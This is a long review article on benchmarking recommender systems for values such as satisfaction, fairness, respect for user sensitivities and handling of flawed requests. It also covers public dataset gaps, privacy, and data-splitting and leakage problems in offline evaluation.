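Satisfaction is simpler to define, since a platform can ask people whether they are satisfied. But few people answer, so companies use the existing answers to train models that predict the missing ones. For each video a user watched, the model uses information such as the user's history, the video's topic and how long the user watched to estimate the chance that the user was satisfied. An offline test uses answers left out of the training and checks whether the model ranks videos that satisfied people above those that did not.

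*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues at Kuaishou, 2026) reports that the company's app collects few survey answers about satisfaction. The app asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" and lets users choose satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. The question appears on about 0.5% of video views, and users click a reply less than 2% of the time, which yields less than one answer per 10,000 views.

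There are so few survey answers that clicks and watch time would outweigh them in ordinary training. Li and colleagues therefore added a small set of parameters that learns only from the survey, while the main ranking model still learns from behaviour. A further step trains the main model to score videos marked "satisfied" above those marked "dissatisfied".

The researchers tested the system offline on pairs of videos with opposite answers, in two settings on the platform. NDCG over the top five items was 0.373 in one setting and 0.378 in the other, compared with 0.358 and 0.356 for SAQRec, an earlier method that also uses survey answers. They then ran a live test for seven days on 5.1% of traffic:

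| Change against the existing system | Setting 1 | Setting 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.93% | +0.53% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.65% | −1.13% |
| Watch time | +0.56% | +0.46% |
| Videos forwarded | +2.18% | +2.05% |

The gains are small but all in the same direction. Because satisfaction and engagement rose together, the results do not show what the system would do when the two conflict. The team's check on the questionnaire has the same limitation. People who answered "satisfied" also engaged more than usual with the video, which Li and colleagues take as evidence of convergent validity. Some agreement is reassuring, but survey answers that always matched behaviour would add no new information. The most useful cases for a benchmark are those where answers and behaviour disagree, such as a video that someone watched to the end and then marked "dissatisfied".

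### Non-response, wording and drift

People who answer a survey may be happier than those who ignore it. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) used a model to estimate satisfaction from customer support transcripts, including those of customers who had not returned a survey. Estimated satisfaction averaged 3.62 in the 537 sessions with a survey and 2.91 in the 8,343 without one. Using only the surveyed sessions would have overstated average satisfaction across all sessions by about 0.7 points. The researchers could check the model only against customers who did answer, so the true gap might be larger or smaller.

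Survey researchers often correct for non-response by giving more weight to groups that answer less, such as younger users. This does not work if satisfaction affects who answers. Suppose 1,000 viewers are satisfied and 1,000 are not, and 10% of the satisfied viewers answer but only 5% of the others do. The survey will show that 67% are satisfied (100 of 150 respondents) instead of 50%. Weighting by age does not change this result if the pattern is the same at every age. *How many federal employees are not satisfied?* (2025), a paper on staff surveys, explains that weighting can even add bias in such cases. It proposes comparing early and late respondents to detect the problem, but a question on a video screen disappears within seconds, leaving few late answers to compare.

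The rule for when to ask can also exclude people. Kuaishou shows its question only after someone has watched a video for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. Li and colleagues chose this rule so that people would judge videos they had actually watched, but it means that videos people reject immediately, which may be the worst recommendations, seldom get a rating.

The value a survey measures depends on how its question is worded. Kuaishou's question is about satisfaction with the current video, while Meta's was about interests and Facebook's about time well spent. Someone could be satisfied with a funny clip, have no lasting interest in its subject and regret the hour spent on similar ones. A shared dataset should therefore include the exact question, the possible answers and the rule for showing the question, and nobody should pool answers to different questions and call them all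 satisfaction.

Answers also go out of date as tastes, content and the app change. For this reason, Kuaishou keeps retraining its system on new answers. A fixed dataset gets no new answers, and it is unclear how often a benchmark would need them. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes POPROX, a research platform that sends news to volunteers and surveys them repeatedly. Its developers found little or no published work on how user experience changes over time, or on how long a change to a recommender takes to have an effect.

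Instant ratings work best for things people consume on the spot, such as videos, songs and articles, and poorly for places they have to travel to, such as a restaurant across town. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) defines the user's welfare as the enjoyment of an activity minus the burden of getting there. If a famous restaurant is worth 8 points to someone and the burden of the trip is 9, recommending it leaves them worse off, while a local café worth 5 points with a burden of 1 would have been a good choice. Under one of the paper's rules, the system recommends a place only if a net benefit is likely enough. Uğurel and Yabe could test the idea only in simulation, because real data do not record where the person would have gone without the recommendation.

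### Respecting a user's sensitivities

*SafeCRS* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeRec, a benchmark that tests whether conversational recommenders, which reply to requests in ordinary language, respect what a user has revealed. In the paper's example, a parent asks for a film for an eight-year-old in which a woman fights monsters, and mentions that the child is terrified of guns. *Resident Evil* fits the plot but would be a terrible choice for this child.

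The researchers took real requests for films and games from Reddit. They drew up 20 sensitivities for films, such as gore, animal deaths and self-harm, and 10 for games. A language model assigned one to each conversation, and the researchers added a matching sentence to the user's message, such as "I'm squeamish, so nothing too graphic please." The sensitivities are therefore invented. In one case, the user wanted a powerful drama like *Manchester by the Sea*, and the added sentence asked for positive portrayals of mental health.

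The safety labels come from existing content ratings. For films, the IMDb Parent Guide grades five kinds of content, including violence and frightening scenes, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). Each sensitivity has a weight for each kind, and the formula is

risk = sum of (weight × severity) / (3 × sum of weights)

The weights for gore are 1 for violence and 0.3 for frightening scenes. A film with moderate levels of both (severity 2) has a risk of (2 + 0.6) / (3 × 1.3) = 0.67. If the violence is moderate but the frightening scenes are mild, the risk falls to 0.59. If DoesTheDogDie, a site where volunteers list upsetting content, has a matching warning for the film, the risk is automatically 1. A recommendation counts as a violation if its risk is at least 0.66, and the main score is the share of violations among the top five or ten recommendations.

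For games, the risk is 0 unless the official rating carries a matching warning, such as "Blood". If it does, the risk is 0.6 for games rated Teen, 0.8 for Mature and 1 for Adults Only. With a threshold of 0.66, no game rated Teen or lower can count as a violation, even if the user asked to avoid blood and the rating warns of it.

Hao and colleagues also trained their own recommenders and report that these produced up to 96.5% fewer violations than GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that gave the best film recommendations among the systems without safety training. About 35% of GPT-5.2's top five films were violations, against 1.2% for a trained version of Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta. Llama's rate was 22% before training, so the training itself cut violations by 94%. The trained model was somewhat less accurate, finding 11.1% of the films that people on Reddit had suggested, compared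 with 13.8% for GPT-5.2.

The reduction is large, but the test favours the trained models because the content ratings that define a violation also supplied their training signal. A useful extra baseline would be GPT-5.2 followed by a simple filter that removes every film above the threshold.

Human reviewers judged fewer than 0.5% of sampled recommendations from two trained models to be unsafe, which supports the main result. But they also found that the films listed as correct answers respected the user's sensitivity in only 74% of the 50 test cases they checked, although these films had passed the automatic check. Missing ratings add further uncertainty. Hao and colleagues state that films without complete ratings count as unsafe, but one of their models had a reported violation rate of 0.06% while 8% of its recommendations lacked complete ratings, so those films cannot have been counted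 as violations.

Rare sensitivities hardly affect the average score. Fear of needles accounts for 0.01% of the film cases, about two of more than 21,000 conversations, and self-harm for 0.8%. For the people who most need protection, a separate score for each sensitivity, with more test cases for the rare ones, would be more informative than the average.

### Challenging a flawed request

SafeRec assumes that the request makes sense. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tests what language models do when it does not. For example, a user may ask for a book printed in type larger than 12 points when the available data do not include type size. A model that simply names a book in response is making up information.

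The benchmark contains 4,623 flawed requests about films, news, local businesses, sports goods and books. Two language models wrote sensible requests based on public datasets and then introduced one flaw into each. Each model reviewed the other's work, and the researchers removed duplicates by hand. One sensible request was for the better of two weight benches for heavy lifting, with a limit of at least 500 pounds. The flawed version replaced that figure with a requirement that the bench support the user and the plates, without giving a weight, and a wrong guess could injure someone.

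Chen and colleagues tested 11 models, which on average noticed 51.5% of the flaws. Nine of them scored between 54% and 60%, while two older Llama models scored about 20%. Results varied widely by type of flaw:

| Flaw | Requests | Average detection |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 1,300 | 10.0% |
| Contradiction within the request or with the data | 1,867 | 62.9% |
| Facts the available data cannot confirm | 1,020 | 76.8% |
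| Unsafe goals or actions the system cannot perform | 436 | 67.2% |

Other language models scored the answers, and human reviewers agreed with their judgments on detection in 95% of a sample of 500. The tested models challenged only 0.55% of sensible requests, so excessive caution was not the problem. When a model's written reasoning identified a flaw, its answer left the flaw out 27% of the time. This rose to 73% when the flaw was missing information.

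A low score for missing information is not always bad, because someone who asks for a good comedy may prefer a quick suggestion to three questions about their taste. The 67.2% for unsafe goals is not a detection rate for unsafe requests, because only half of the 436 requests concern safety, law or privacy. The other half ask for actions the system cannot perform. More than half of the unsafe requests are about sports goods and none are about films, so the benchmark is better evidence about the safety of shopping assistants than of film recommenders.

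The following table sets out where each measure fits and its main known failure.

| Value | Domain | Data needed | Measure | Main known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness to users | Jobs and other services with user accounts | Accuracy for each user, plus group membership for group comparisons | Inequality of NDCG between groups and individuals | Group averages hide gaps between individuals |
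| Fairness to suppliers | Music, marketplaces, recruitment | Ranked lists and relevance labels | Inequality of exposure, reported beside accuracy | Combined scores can rate poor, unfair lists as nearly perfect |
| Satisfaction | Short video, music, news | Survey answers linked to items | NDCG on items with answers | People who answer may be more satisfied than the rest |
| Respect for sensitivities | Films, games | Content ratings and a stated sensitivity | Share of top recommendations that break it | Ratings and human judgement differ, and rare sensitivities barely count |
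| Handling of flawed requests | Conversational shopping, book and local search | Requests with a known flaw and the relevant facts | Share of flaws detected | Unsafe requests share a score with impossible ones |

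## Choosing a dataset, and why few domains have an agreed one

Because different values call for different data, anyone testing for a value should ask six questions about a dataset first:

- Who is in it? Ploshkin, Baikalov and colleagues (2025), in *Yambda-5B*, describe 4.8 billion events from the Russian streaming service Yandex Music. They drew their million users from people who had been active at least 10 times in the first ten months and at least once afterwards. This leaves out everyone who gave up on the service in those ten months, and some of them may have left because they disliked the recommendations.
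- What did the system show? Without this, nobody can tell an item the user rejected from one the user never saw. Yambda has a flag that separates songs people found themselves from songs the service recommended, which made up 49% of listens. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) uses data from Kuaishou that lack the order in which videos appeared, so researchers cannot work out how prominently the app placed each one.
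- Which signals did the publisher keep? VK-LSVD, a 2025 release from the Russian social network VK, covers 40 billion video views. Poslavsky, Dorn and colleagues (2026), in *VK-LSVD*, list watch time, likes, dislikes, shares, bookmarks, visits to the author's profile and opened comments. Users pressed "dislike" on only about 3 in 10,000 views, so the absence of a dislike is weak evidence that someone was content.
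- Did users say what they wanted or thought? MovieLens, a collection of film ratings first released in 1998, does contain opinions. But Beel, Wegmeth and colleagues (2024), in *Informed Dataset Selection with 'Algorithm Performance Spaces'*, cite a finding that nearly half of its users entered all their ratings within a single day. Many of the ratings are probably memories of films seen long before.
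- Does it include the items themselves? VK-LSVD replaces each video with 64 numbers from the company's own model, so nobody can go back and label the videos for violence or political content.
- What does the licence allow? VK-LSVD is free for academic and commercial research. LFM-1b and LFM-2b, two large sets of music listening histories, are closed to the public because of licensing restrictions, according to Ploshkin and colleagues. *Revisiting Content-Based Music Recommendation* (2026) nevertheless builds a benchmark on both. Researchers who lack a copy cannot check its results.

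### News as a worked case

News seems well supplied with public data. In *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*, the developers of the POPROX platform listed six datasets available in 2025: MIND and IDEA (in English), EB-NeRD (Danish), Adressa (Norwegian), plista (German) and NPR (Portuguese). They counted Globo, from Brazil, among those that researchers could no longer obtain, although van Drunen and Vrijenhoek (2025), in *How public datasets constrain the development of diversity-aware news recommender systems*, link to a copy of it. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek compare the four that news researchers use most:

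| | MIND | Adressa | Globo | EB-NeRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Microsoft's news site | Local newspaper | National news portal | National tabloid |
| Period | Six weeks in 2019 | Three months in 2017 | 16 days in 2017 | Six weeks in 2023 |
| Articles shown but not clicked | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Full text | No, and links are dead | No, and links are dead | No | Yes |
| Facts about readers | Reading history only | City and device | Region and device | Postcode, with age and gender for a few |

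These datasets are all good enough for predicting clicks, but the values discussed earlier are harder to measure with them. None has labels for the viewpoints in its articles. Researchers can try to infer viewpoints from the article text in EB-NeRD, but a team starting with MIND today would have only titles and abstracts to search for party names. MIND also puts all political news in one broad category, so its categories can't show whether a reader prefers one party to another. Only about 30% of its articles are news, and the rest cover subjects such as sport, food and lifestyle.

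The dates EB-NeRD covers are another limitation. Ekstra Bladet, the tabloid behind the dataset, chose weeks without elections or holidays because such events might trigger unusual behaviour. That makes sense for a contest in predicting clicks, but it leaves out the weeks that matter most for democratic values. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek cite research at the same newspaper which found that its recommenders increased the amount of soft news people read during an election.

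Public data can be missing for even simpler values, such as giving readers the topics they ask for. POPROX asks its subscribers to rate 14 topics on a five-point scale from "Not at all interested" to "Very interested". Its developers knew of no public dataset with such declared interests and could not find a news recommendation paper that used them.

A click log cannot replace the missing answers. Suppose a reader says she has no interest in celebrity news, but 40% of her past clicks were on celebrity stories. The calibration measure for news would give a list with 40% celebrity stories the best possible score because it matches her history, but by her own account it is a bad list. Researchers who have only the clicks cannot detect this conflict, so they cannot use any of the datasets the developers listed to test whether recommendations match users' declared interests.

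The POPROX team had to improvise by training a model on only the headlines in MIND, then giving it written definitions of the 14 topics as if they were headlines. To check whether the recommendations respected subscribers' wishes, the team mostly read them themselves, a method they called "taste-testing" and found unsatisfactory. They also found that few offline accuracy measures account for declared preferences.

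Someone could collect the missing data. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026) surveyed 850 people, 595 of whom answered enough qualification questions correctly to join the main study. Respondents rated how far they agreed with statements about each political topic, and the recommender used readers' political stance and interests to adjust its scores. A public benchmark would need similar answers from more people, linked to the articles each person saw and how they reacted. Even then, a perfect fidelity score would not show how good the feed was, since POPROX's developers point out that giving readers more control may conflict with showing them informative news.

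### Other domains

The largest recent releases are short-video datasets. VK-LSVD includes the age, gender and location of 10 million users, so researchers can check whether a recommender predicts equally well for different groups. Shang and Li (2025), in *A Large-scale Dataset with Behavior, Attributes, and Content of Mobile Short-video Platform*, recruited 10,000 volunteers, who may not behave like other users. Their dataset is much smaller but includes the content of the videos, and they used it to study filter bubbles. Much of the remaining evidence comes from Kuaishou, the source of five of the ten earlier datasets in Poslavsky and colleagues' comparison.

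In the Kuaishou data used for *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, about 29% of users pressed "Do not recommend" or "Report" on at least one video. These signals show what people don't want more directly than a short watch time does, and a test of safety could use them. Mozilla's YouTube Regrets project collected similar complaints, but the public data are totals with no user profiles, so nobody can test a personalised recommender on them.

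Music datasets often lack the information needed to test whether a recommender is fair to musicians. Yambda identifies artists only by number, so researchers can measure how evenly a recommender spreads exposure but not whether it neglects women or local musicians. *Beyond the past* (2025) presents nearly 900 million Deezer plays of songs that users chose themselves, a restriction meant to exclude the influence of Deezer's own recommender. The data cover only the 50,000 most popular tracks, which makes them a poor test of exposure for little-known artists. MLHD+, a cleaned set of listening histories from Last.fm, is more useful for testing fairness to musicians because its artist identifiers link to MusicBrainz, an open database of artists and releases. *Before They Were Cool* (2026) used it to study whether early fans abandon artists who become popular.

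Shopping datasets record purchases and the steps that led to them. *Multi-Behavior Recommender Systems* (2025) describes several from Chinese retailers, including Tmall, which logs clicks, favourites, additions to the cart and purchases. Researchers usually try to predict the purchase, but a purchase does not show whether the buyer was glad of it a month later. Amazon's product reviews come closer to showing this, but only for people who chose to write one. Reviews and ratings are also one-off judgements, so *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), which simulates how recommendations shape later consumption, uses purchase records instead. T-ECD, a shopping dataset with 135 billion interactions, is synthetic, so good results on it may not carry over to real shoppers.

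Conversational systems have the advantage that users state what they want. *Reddit2Deezer* (2026) links real music requests from Reddit to tracks on Deezer. It includes the original messages, for authenticity, and a paraphrased version that should remain reproducible for longer.

The table summarises the main options.

| Domain | Main public datasets | Signals recorded | Values they allow one to measure | What is missing |
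|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | MovieLens, Netflix Prize | Ratings from 1 to 5; an extension of MovieLens adds interest in watching | Agreement with stated opinions, exposure of films | What people saw on screen, and whether viewing was time well spent |
| News | MIND, EB-NeRD, Adressa | Clicks; reading time in EB-NeRD and Adressa | Topic diversity; tone, and viewpoints after labelling, in EB-NeRD | Declared interests, viewpoint labels, election periods |
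| Short video | VK-LSVD (2025), Shang and Li's dataset (2025), KuaiRec and other Kuaishou data | Watch time, likes, dislikes, shares, some reports | Fairness between groups of users, variety, avoidance of unwanted videos | Survey answers, and the videos themselves in VK-LSVD |
| Music | Yambda (2025), Deezer plays (2025), MLHD+ | Plays; likes and dislikes in Yambda | Exposure of artists, variety | Satisfaction, and details of artists in Yambda |
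| Shopping | Amazon Reviews, Tmall, Taobao | Reviews, clicks, carts, purchases | Satisfaction among reviewers, exposure of products | Regret, and the views of buyers who write no review |
| Jobs | RecSys Challenge 2016, now a dead link | Reactions to job adverts | Few while the data are unavailable | Hiring outcomes linked to applicants' group membership |
| Conversational systems | Reddit2Deezer (2026), SafeRec (2026) | Requests and suggested items | Fit with the request; respect for sensitivities in SafeRec | Whether the person liked what they were recommended |

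### Which datasets researchers use

Mancino and colleagues found 270 datasets in 517 papers with offline tests, and 46.1% of those datasets appear in only one paper. The average paper used about three. Films account for 361 uses, roughly a quarter of the total, followed by shopping (263), fashion (138), travel and local places (125), and music (119). Video accounts for 45 uses, news for 27 and conversational systems for two, and jobs have no separate category.

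Nearly half of the datasets on the list appear only once, but these account for only about 8% of all uses, so research is concentrated on the rest. Counting different releases of MovieLens as separate datasets also makes research look somewhat more scattered than it is.

The survey by Mancino and colleagues appeared in September 2026 but covers papers from 2001 to 2024, so datasets released in 2025 and 2026 could not affect its totals. They found the papers through 11 well-cited surveys on technical topics such as graph-based or session-based recommendation, so they could easily have missed research on a single domain. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek searched for news recommendation directly and found 171 papers from 2022 to 2024 that built and tested a model. MIND alone appeared 98 times, more than three times as often as all news datasets combined in the larger survey.

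News already has something close to an agreed dataset, since 57% of those papers used MIND. Microsoft published it with code and a competition, and the task was to rank articles by how likely a user was to click them. News has no agreed dataset for anything other than predicting clicks.

### Data that companies withhold or withdraw

The best-documented cause is that researchers cannot get many of the datasets. Mancino and colleagues classified the availability of 265 datasets and found that 47 were proprietary and another 30 were no longer shared. Of the 186 that had a link, 154 had one that worked, which is only 58% of the 265.

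A dataset's availability can also improve. In 2025, Ploshkin and colleagues described the original Last.fm listening histories as unavailable, but the cleaned version, MLHD+, was in use in November 2026. Someone needs to keep a benchmark online and state clearly who may use it.

But publishing a dataset does not ensure that researchers will use it. In September 2014, the makers of Docear, a program for organising academic papers, released details of more than 300,000 recommendations. According to *Real-World Recommender Systems for Academia* (2017), 31 researchers asked for the data over the next two and a half years and, as far as the makers knew, none published an analysis. MovieLens had 140,000 downloads in 2014 alone, though having to ask for the Docear data may have put some researchers off.

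Companies that publish data also influence what researchers test. The organisers of a 2024 contest based on EB-NeRD spoke of normative challenges and encouraged entrants to consider goals beyond accuracy, but they chose the winner by how well systems ranked clicked articles above unclicked ones. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek report that the entries maximised accuracy alone. A news company has little reason to pay for viewpoint labels that mainly help outsiders, so van Drunen and Vrijenhoek look to public broadcasters, which have suitable articles and a duty to inform. The EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers request data to study the effects of large platforms, but van Drunen and Vrijenhoek think this right probably does not cover building alternative recommenders.

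### Privacy

Privacy explains some of the gaps, especially in data for testing values. A test of viewpoint diversity or safety may require someone's political views or fear of self-harm scenes, which are more sensitive than a list of clicked headlines. MIND protects its readers by including only their activity, so nobody can use it to tell whether a recommender works worse for poorer or older people. EB-NeRD gives gender for only 7% of users and an age group for 3%.

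Anonymisation can also push researchers back to familiar data. *TriGen* (2026) concerns recommendations that respond to a product the user has just clicked. Researchers usually test such systems on data from Alimama, Alibaba's advertising business, but anonymisation has left that data without usable product text. *TriGen* instead used Amazon reviews, which include product text but do not record the triggering click, so it had to simulate the click.

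Privacy cannot be the whole explanation, because companies make such different choices. VK published the age, gender and location of 10 million people but removed the videos. Shang and Li obtained both user attributes and content by asking for volunteers. Asking for volunteers seems more promising for a values benchmark, since people who agree to take part can also answer questions.

### Familiar datasets and general-purpose methods

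Researchers favour familiar data and seldom explain why it suits their purpose. Vente, Heep and colleagues (2025), in *APS Explorer*, read all 58 full papers from the 2024 RecSys conference, the field's main annual meeting. Amazon data appeared in 22 and MovieLens in 20. Only eight explained why their datasets were suitable, while most of the rest called them "real-world", public or popular. A year earlier, Beel and colleagues had found no detailed justification in any of 41 papers, 18 of which described their data as "benchmark" or "widely used". Owie (2026) notes in *FINALLY* that failing to justify a dataset does not prove it was the wrong choice.

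It is harder to show that reviewers are responsible. Cremonesi and Jannach (2021), in *Progress in recommender systems research*, argue that unexplained choices get through because of pressure to publish and because reviewers care more about new models than about test design. They call their account of the causes "thoughts and speculations", and none of these counts of papers can show what reviewers asked for. Researchers may instead choose MovieLens because it is easy to download and lets them compare results with earlier work. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026) finds that even studies that check other people's findings rely heavily on MovieLens, Amazon and Last.fm.

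This habit causes problems when the data do not fit the question. Cremonesi and Jannach describe a common procedure in which researchers count every MovieLens rating as a positive signal, even one-star ratings. The test then measures how well a system predicts which film someone will rate next. That makes it unsuitable for studying satisfaction, because a film the viewer hated would count as a success. Vente and colleagues built a tool to help people choose among 96 datasets. It also treats every rating as positive, and it compares datasets by the accuracy of 29 algorithms. It can show which datasets are redundant for testing accuracy, but not which are suitable for testing a value.

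A related cause is that researchers present their methods as suitable for any domain. POPROX's developers describe pressure from reviewers and the wider community to show that findings hold across several datasets or domains. That favours data with only the fields most domains share, such as a user, an item and a click, over richer data that only one domain has. *RedMall* (2026), for instance, presents a recommender for online shopping and tests it on three sets of Amazon reviews, on the company's own data and on MovieLens, whose film ratings are an odd test of a shopping recommender. Using several Amazon sets may not add much breadth, because Beel and colleagues ran 29 algorithms on 95 datasets and found that the algorithms performed similarly on most of the Amazon ones.

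But this pressure may be weaker than it looks. Mancino and colleagues found that two shopping datasets, YooChoose and Diginetica, dominate research on session-based recommendation, which predicts the next click within a single visit. Where no suitable dataset exists, as in research on systems that keep each person's data on their own device, researchers adapt MovieLens. They seem willing to change datasets when a better one appears for a task they already care about. Cremonesi and Jannach recommend starting with a problem in one domain and generalising afterwards, which would give researchers more reason to look for a better dataset.

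### Disagreement about the value

Even with open data and willing researchers, people would still have to agree on what to measure. Stray and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that no single definition of value fits every recommender, partly because people disagree politically and partly because value depends on context. For example, a newsroom that wants to create well-informed specialists needs data on what its readers already know, while one that wants to promote tolerance needs data on which groups its readers regard as opponents. Political parties and social divisions also differ between countries. Van Drunen and Vrijenhoek conclude that no single dataset is likely to serve every kind of diversity, and that societies will need their own.

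This is a strong reason not to expect one values benchmark for all news, but it explains less about why other values lack one. Stray and colleagues point out that public policy already uses established sets of well-being measures that combine people's reports of how they feel with facts about their lives, and that an IEEE standard collects the measures most relevant to AI. None of the main datasets in the table includes such measures, so the lack of an accepted definition cannot be the only obstacle.

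Disagreement over ideals also does not explain why datasets lack basic information. Newsrooms with very different ideals could all use the full text of articles, a record of what each reader saw, and readers' statements about what they wanted.

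## Fixing the split, the candidate items and the baselines

Two teams can test the same recommenders on the same news dataset and name different winners, because each team has to decide which readers to keep, which part of the log to hide, which articles the systems may rank, and how carefully to set up the competing systems. Hidasi and Czapp (2023), in *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems*, put defining the task before these decisions, because the test has to fit the task. An app that picks the next song needs a different test from a newsletter that sends ten stories every morning.

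A team should also write down its decisions before seeing any results. Otherwise it can try several reasonable set-ups and, without meaning to cheat, keep the one that favors its own system.

### Removing users with little data

Researchers often begin with k-core filtering, which keeps only users and items with at least k interactions, typically 5 or 10. Such filters made up more than half of the changes to logs that Mancino and colleagues recorded. In 202 of the 517 papers they reviewed, researchers either didn't describe how they prepared the data or only cited earlier work.

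One reason to filter out users with few interactions is that a single click cannot be used for both training and testing. The MovieLens team, which leaves users with fewer than 20 ratings out of most releases, also argues that people's first ratings depend heavily on which films the site showed them when they joined.

*Data Pruning in Recommender Systems Research* (Beel and Brunel, 2019) measured the effect of such pruning by running six algorithms on an unfiltered MovieLens release. Users with fewer than 20 ratings were 42% of all users but contributed only 5% of the ratings. The average prediction error was 1.03 stars for these users and 0.84 for everyone else. Across all ratings it was 0.86, so the users the systems served worst barely affected the average. Weighting the two groups by their number of users would give about 0.92.

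The six algorithms finished in the same order with and without the filter, but Beel and Brunel expected that heavier filtering or more varied algorithms might change the order. Winter's bachelor's thesis, *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML* (2025), supports that expectation with tests of 11 algorithms on five datasets. Keeping only users with at least five interactions left 75% of the users in Gowalla, a dataset of places people visited, but 14% in Yelp's reviews. On Yelp, a method that compares similar users performed best except at thresholds of 5, 10 and 20 interactions, where another method did better. On MovieLens, recommending the most popular films performed best at a threshold of 50.

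Removing light users from a dataset does the most damage when the value being tested is fairness. Suppose 60% of an app's readers are heavy users and 40% are light users. Recommender A has an average NDCG of 0.30 for heavy users and 0.10 for light users, while B has 0.28 and 0.20. B has the higher average across all readers, 0.25 to 0.22, and treats the two groups more equally. If researchers remove the light users, A scores higher, 0.30 to 0.28, and the results no longer show the gap between the groups.

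Filtering items causes a similar problem for exposure, because it removes the least-known artists and sellers. Even Rampisela, in a study of fairness, kept only users and items with at least five interactions. This filter is standard and makes results easier to compare with other studies, but a test on the filtered data cannot measure how fairly a system treats newcomers.

Researchers also need to report whether they repeated the filter that removes users and items with too few interactions. Removing a user lowers the interaction count of every item that user touched, which can push some items below the threshold, and removing those items lowers the counts of other users. All remaining users and items are sure to meet the threshold only if researchers repeat the filter until nothing changes. Mancino and colleagues found almost no papers that reported doing so.

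Researchers should also apply any threshold to training data only. If they count interactions over the whole log, a reader with two clicks before the test period and four during it passes a threshold of five, although nobody could have known that when the test period began. Beel and Brunel advise researchers who filter to report results for the full data as well.

### How a model learns from the future

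There are three common ways to choose which part of the log to hide:

- A random split hides interactions picked at random. The model may learn from what a reader clicked in June and then predict what she clicked in May.
- A leave-one-out split usually hides each user's last interaction. The model sees only the earlier part of that user's history, but it also sees what other people did later.
- A fixed-date split trains the model on everything before a certain date and tests it on what happened afterwards.

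Leave-one-out can let a recommender learn from events that happened after the visit it is tested on. Suppose Anna last opens a news app in March. Ben read many of the same stories as Anna during the winter and many of the same stories as Carla in May. A recommender that learns from similarities between users can connect Anna to Carla through Ben. It may then recommend a story for Anna's March visit that wasn't written until May.

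Ji, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *A Critical Study on Data Leakage in Recommender System Offline Evaluation*, measured this effect with four well-known models and ten years of data from each of four datasets. In one experiment, they tested the models on users whose last interaction fell in year 5. They trained each model on data up to the end of that year, then added later data one year at a time up to year 10. All four models began to recommend items that did not exist at the time of the prediction. With all ten years included, such items made up about 8% of one neural model's recommendations on Yelp (5,205 of 61,860).

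Leakage can raise or lower a model's scores. The extra data can help the model, but it can also lead it to recommend items that do not exist yet, which never count as correct. With leakage, the same neural model's NDCG rose by as much as 89.5% on Amazon music data and fell by as much as 35.5% on Amazon electronics data. The ranking of the four models also changed, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score cannot correct a leaky test.

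Leaky splits have remained common. In *Time to Split*, Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues (2025) examined 75 papers from 2022 to 2024 on sequential recommenders, which predict the next item from the order of earlier ones. Of these papers, 77.3% used leave-one-out, and only 6.7% combined a fixed date with the task of predicting the next item. Software may be partly responsible, since only one of eight popular toolkits directly supported that combination. Some datasets also can't be split by date. Rampisela used fixed dates for two datasets but had to split two others at random because they lacked timestamps.

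### What to predict after the cut-off date

A fixed date prevents leakage but does not complete the design, because a user may do many things after that date. Gusak and colleagues took as their reference a test that predicts each later interaction in turn, using everything the user did before it. They regard this as closest to how a running system works, but it takes a lot of computing. They then tried hundreds of versions of three models on eight datasets and checked how well cheaper designs reproduced the reference ranking:

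| Design | Average Kendall's tau with the reference (NDCG, top 10) |
|---|---|
| Fixed date, predict one later interaction chosen at random | 0.91 |
| Fixed date, predict the user's last interaction | 0.83 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.71 |
| Fixed date, predict the first interaction after the date | 0.62 |
| Fixed date, predict all later interactions at once | 0.43 |

Two of the fixed-date designs did worse than leave-one-out. One tests on each user's first interaction after the date, which is a poor choice because the cut-off usually falls while the user is away, so that interaction starts a new session. On the music service Zvuk, the median gap before it was four days, compared with 14 seconds between interactions in general. The other design tests on all interactions after the date at once, which is a different task from predicting the next item. On a MovieLens dataset, one model ranked first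 in the reference test and last under this design.

These figures measure agreement with a design the researchers consider realistic, not with results from real users. Leave-one-out did better when the researchers compared only the best version of each model, and its rankings then closely matched the reference. Leave-one-out, though leaky, therefore seems less harmful for choosing between types of model than for choosing the settings of one. The right target also depends on the task. For a morning newsletter, everything a reader opens from that day's edition may be a more natural target than the next click.

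A longer test period includes more users but is less realistic. When Gusak and colleagues reserved the last 10% of interactions for testing, between 10% and 44% of users were left in the test, whereas leave-one-out includes everyone. On Zvuk, the 10% split gave an eight-day test with over 8,000 users, which seems workable. On one MovieLens dataset, the test period lasted 1,100 days, far longer than a company would leave a model without an update.

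The validation data used to choose a model's settings should come from a separate period just before the test period. Researchers can then retrain the chosen model on both the training and validation data. Retraining makes a large difference if tastes change quickly. On Amazon beauty products, it raised one model's NDCG from 0.022 to 0.040. Retraining only one of two systems makes a comparison unfair, so the protocol must specify this step for every system.

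### One label, several procedures

A protocol needs to specify more than the name of its split. Mancino and colleagues examined 1,497 combinations of paper and dataset and found that 57% used random splits, including random leave-one-out. Another 14.5% held out each user's latest interaction, and 12.3% used what the survey calls a temporal hold-out.

An "80/20 temporal split" can mean two different procedures. One team might train on everything before 1 June. Another might train on the first 80% of each reader's clicks, so one reader's training data may end in February and another's in August. Only the first team's test is free of leakage, but their papers could describe the split in the same words. "Leave-one-out" is just as ambiguous, because the hidden interaction may be the user's last or a random one.

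A further 8.4% of the combinations reused a split from an earlier paper or from the dataset's publisher. Reuse makes scores easier to compare, but sometimes nobody can find out how the original split was made. In 3.7% of cases, the researchers did not describe the split or described it too vaguely to reconstruct. Three-quarters of the tests of sequential recommenders held out the latest interaction, but no method was used in most tests of recommenders based on large language models.

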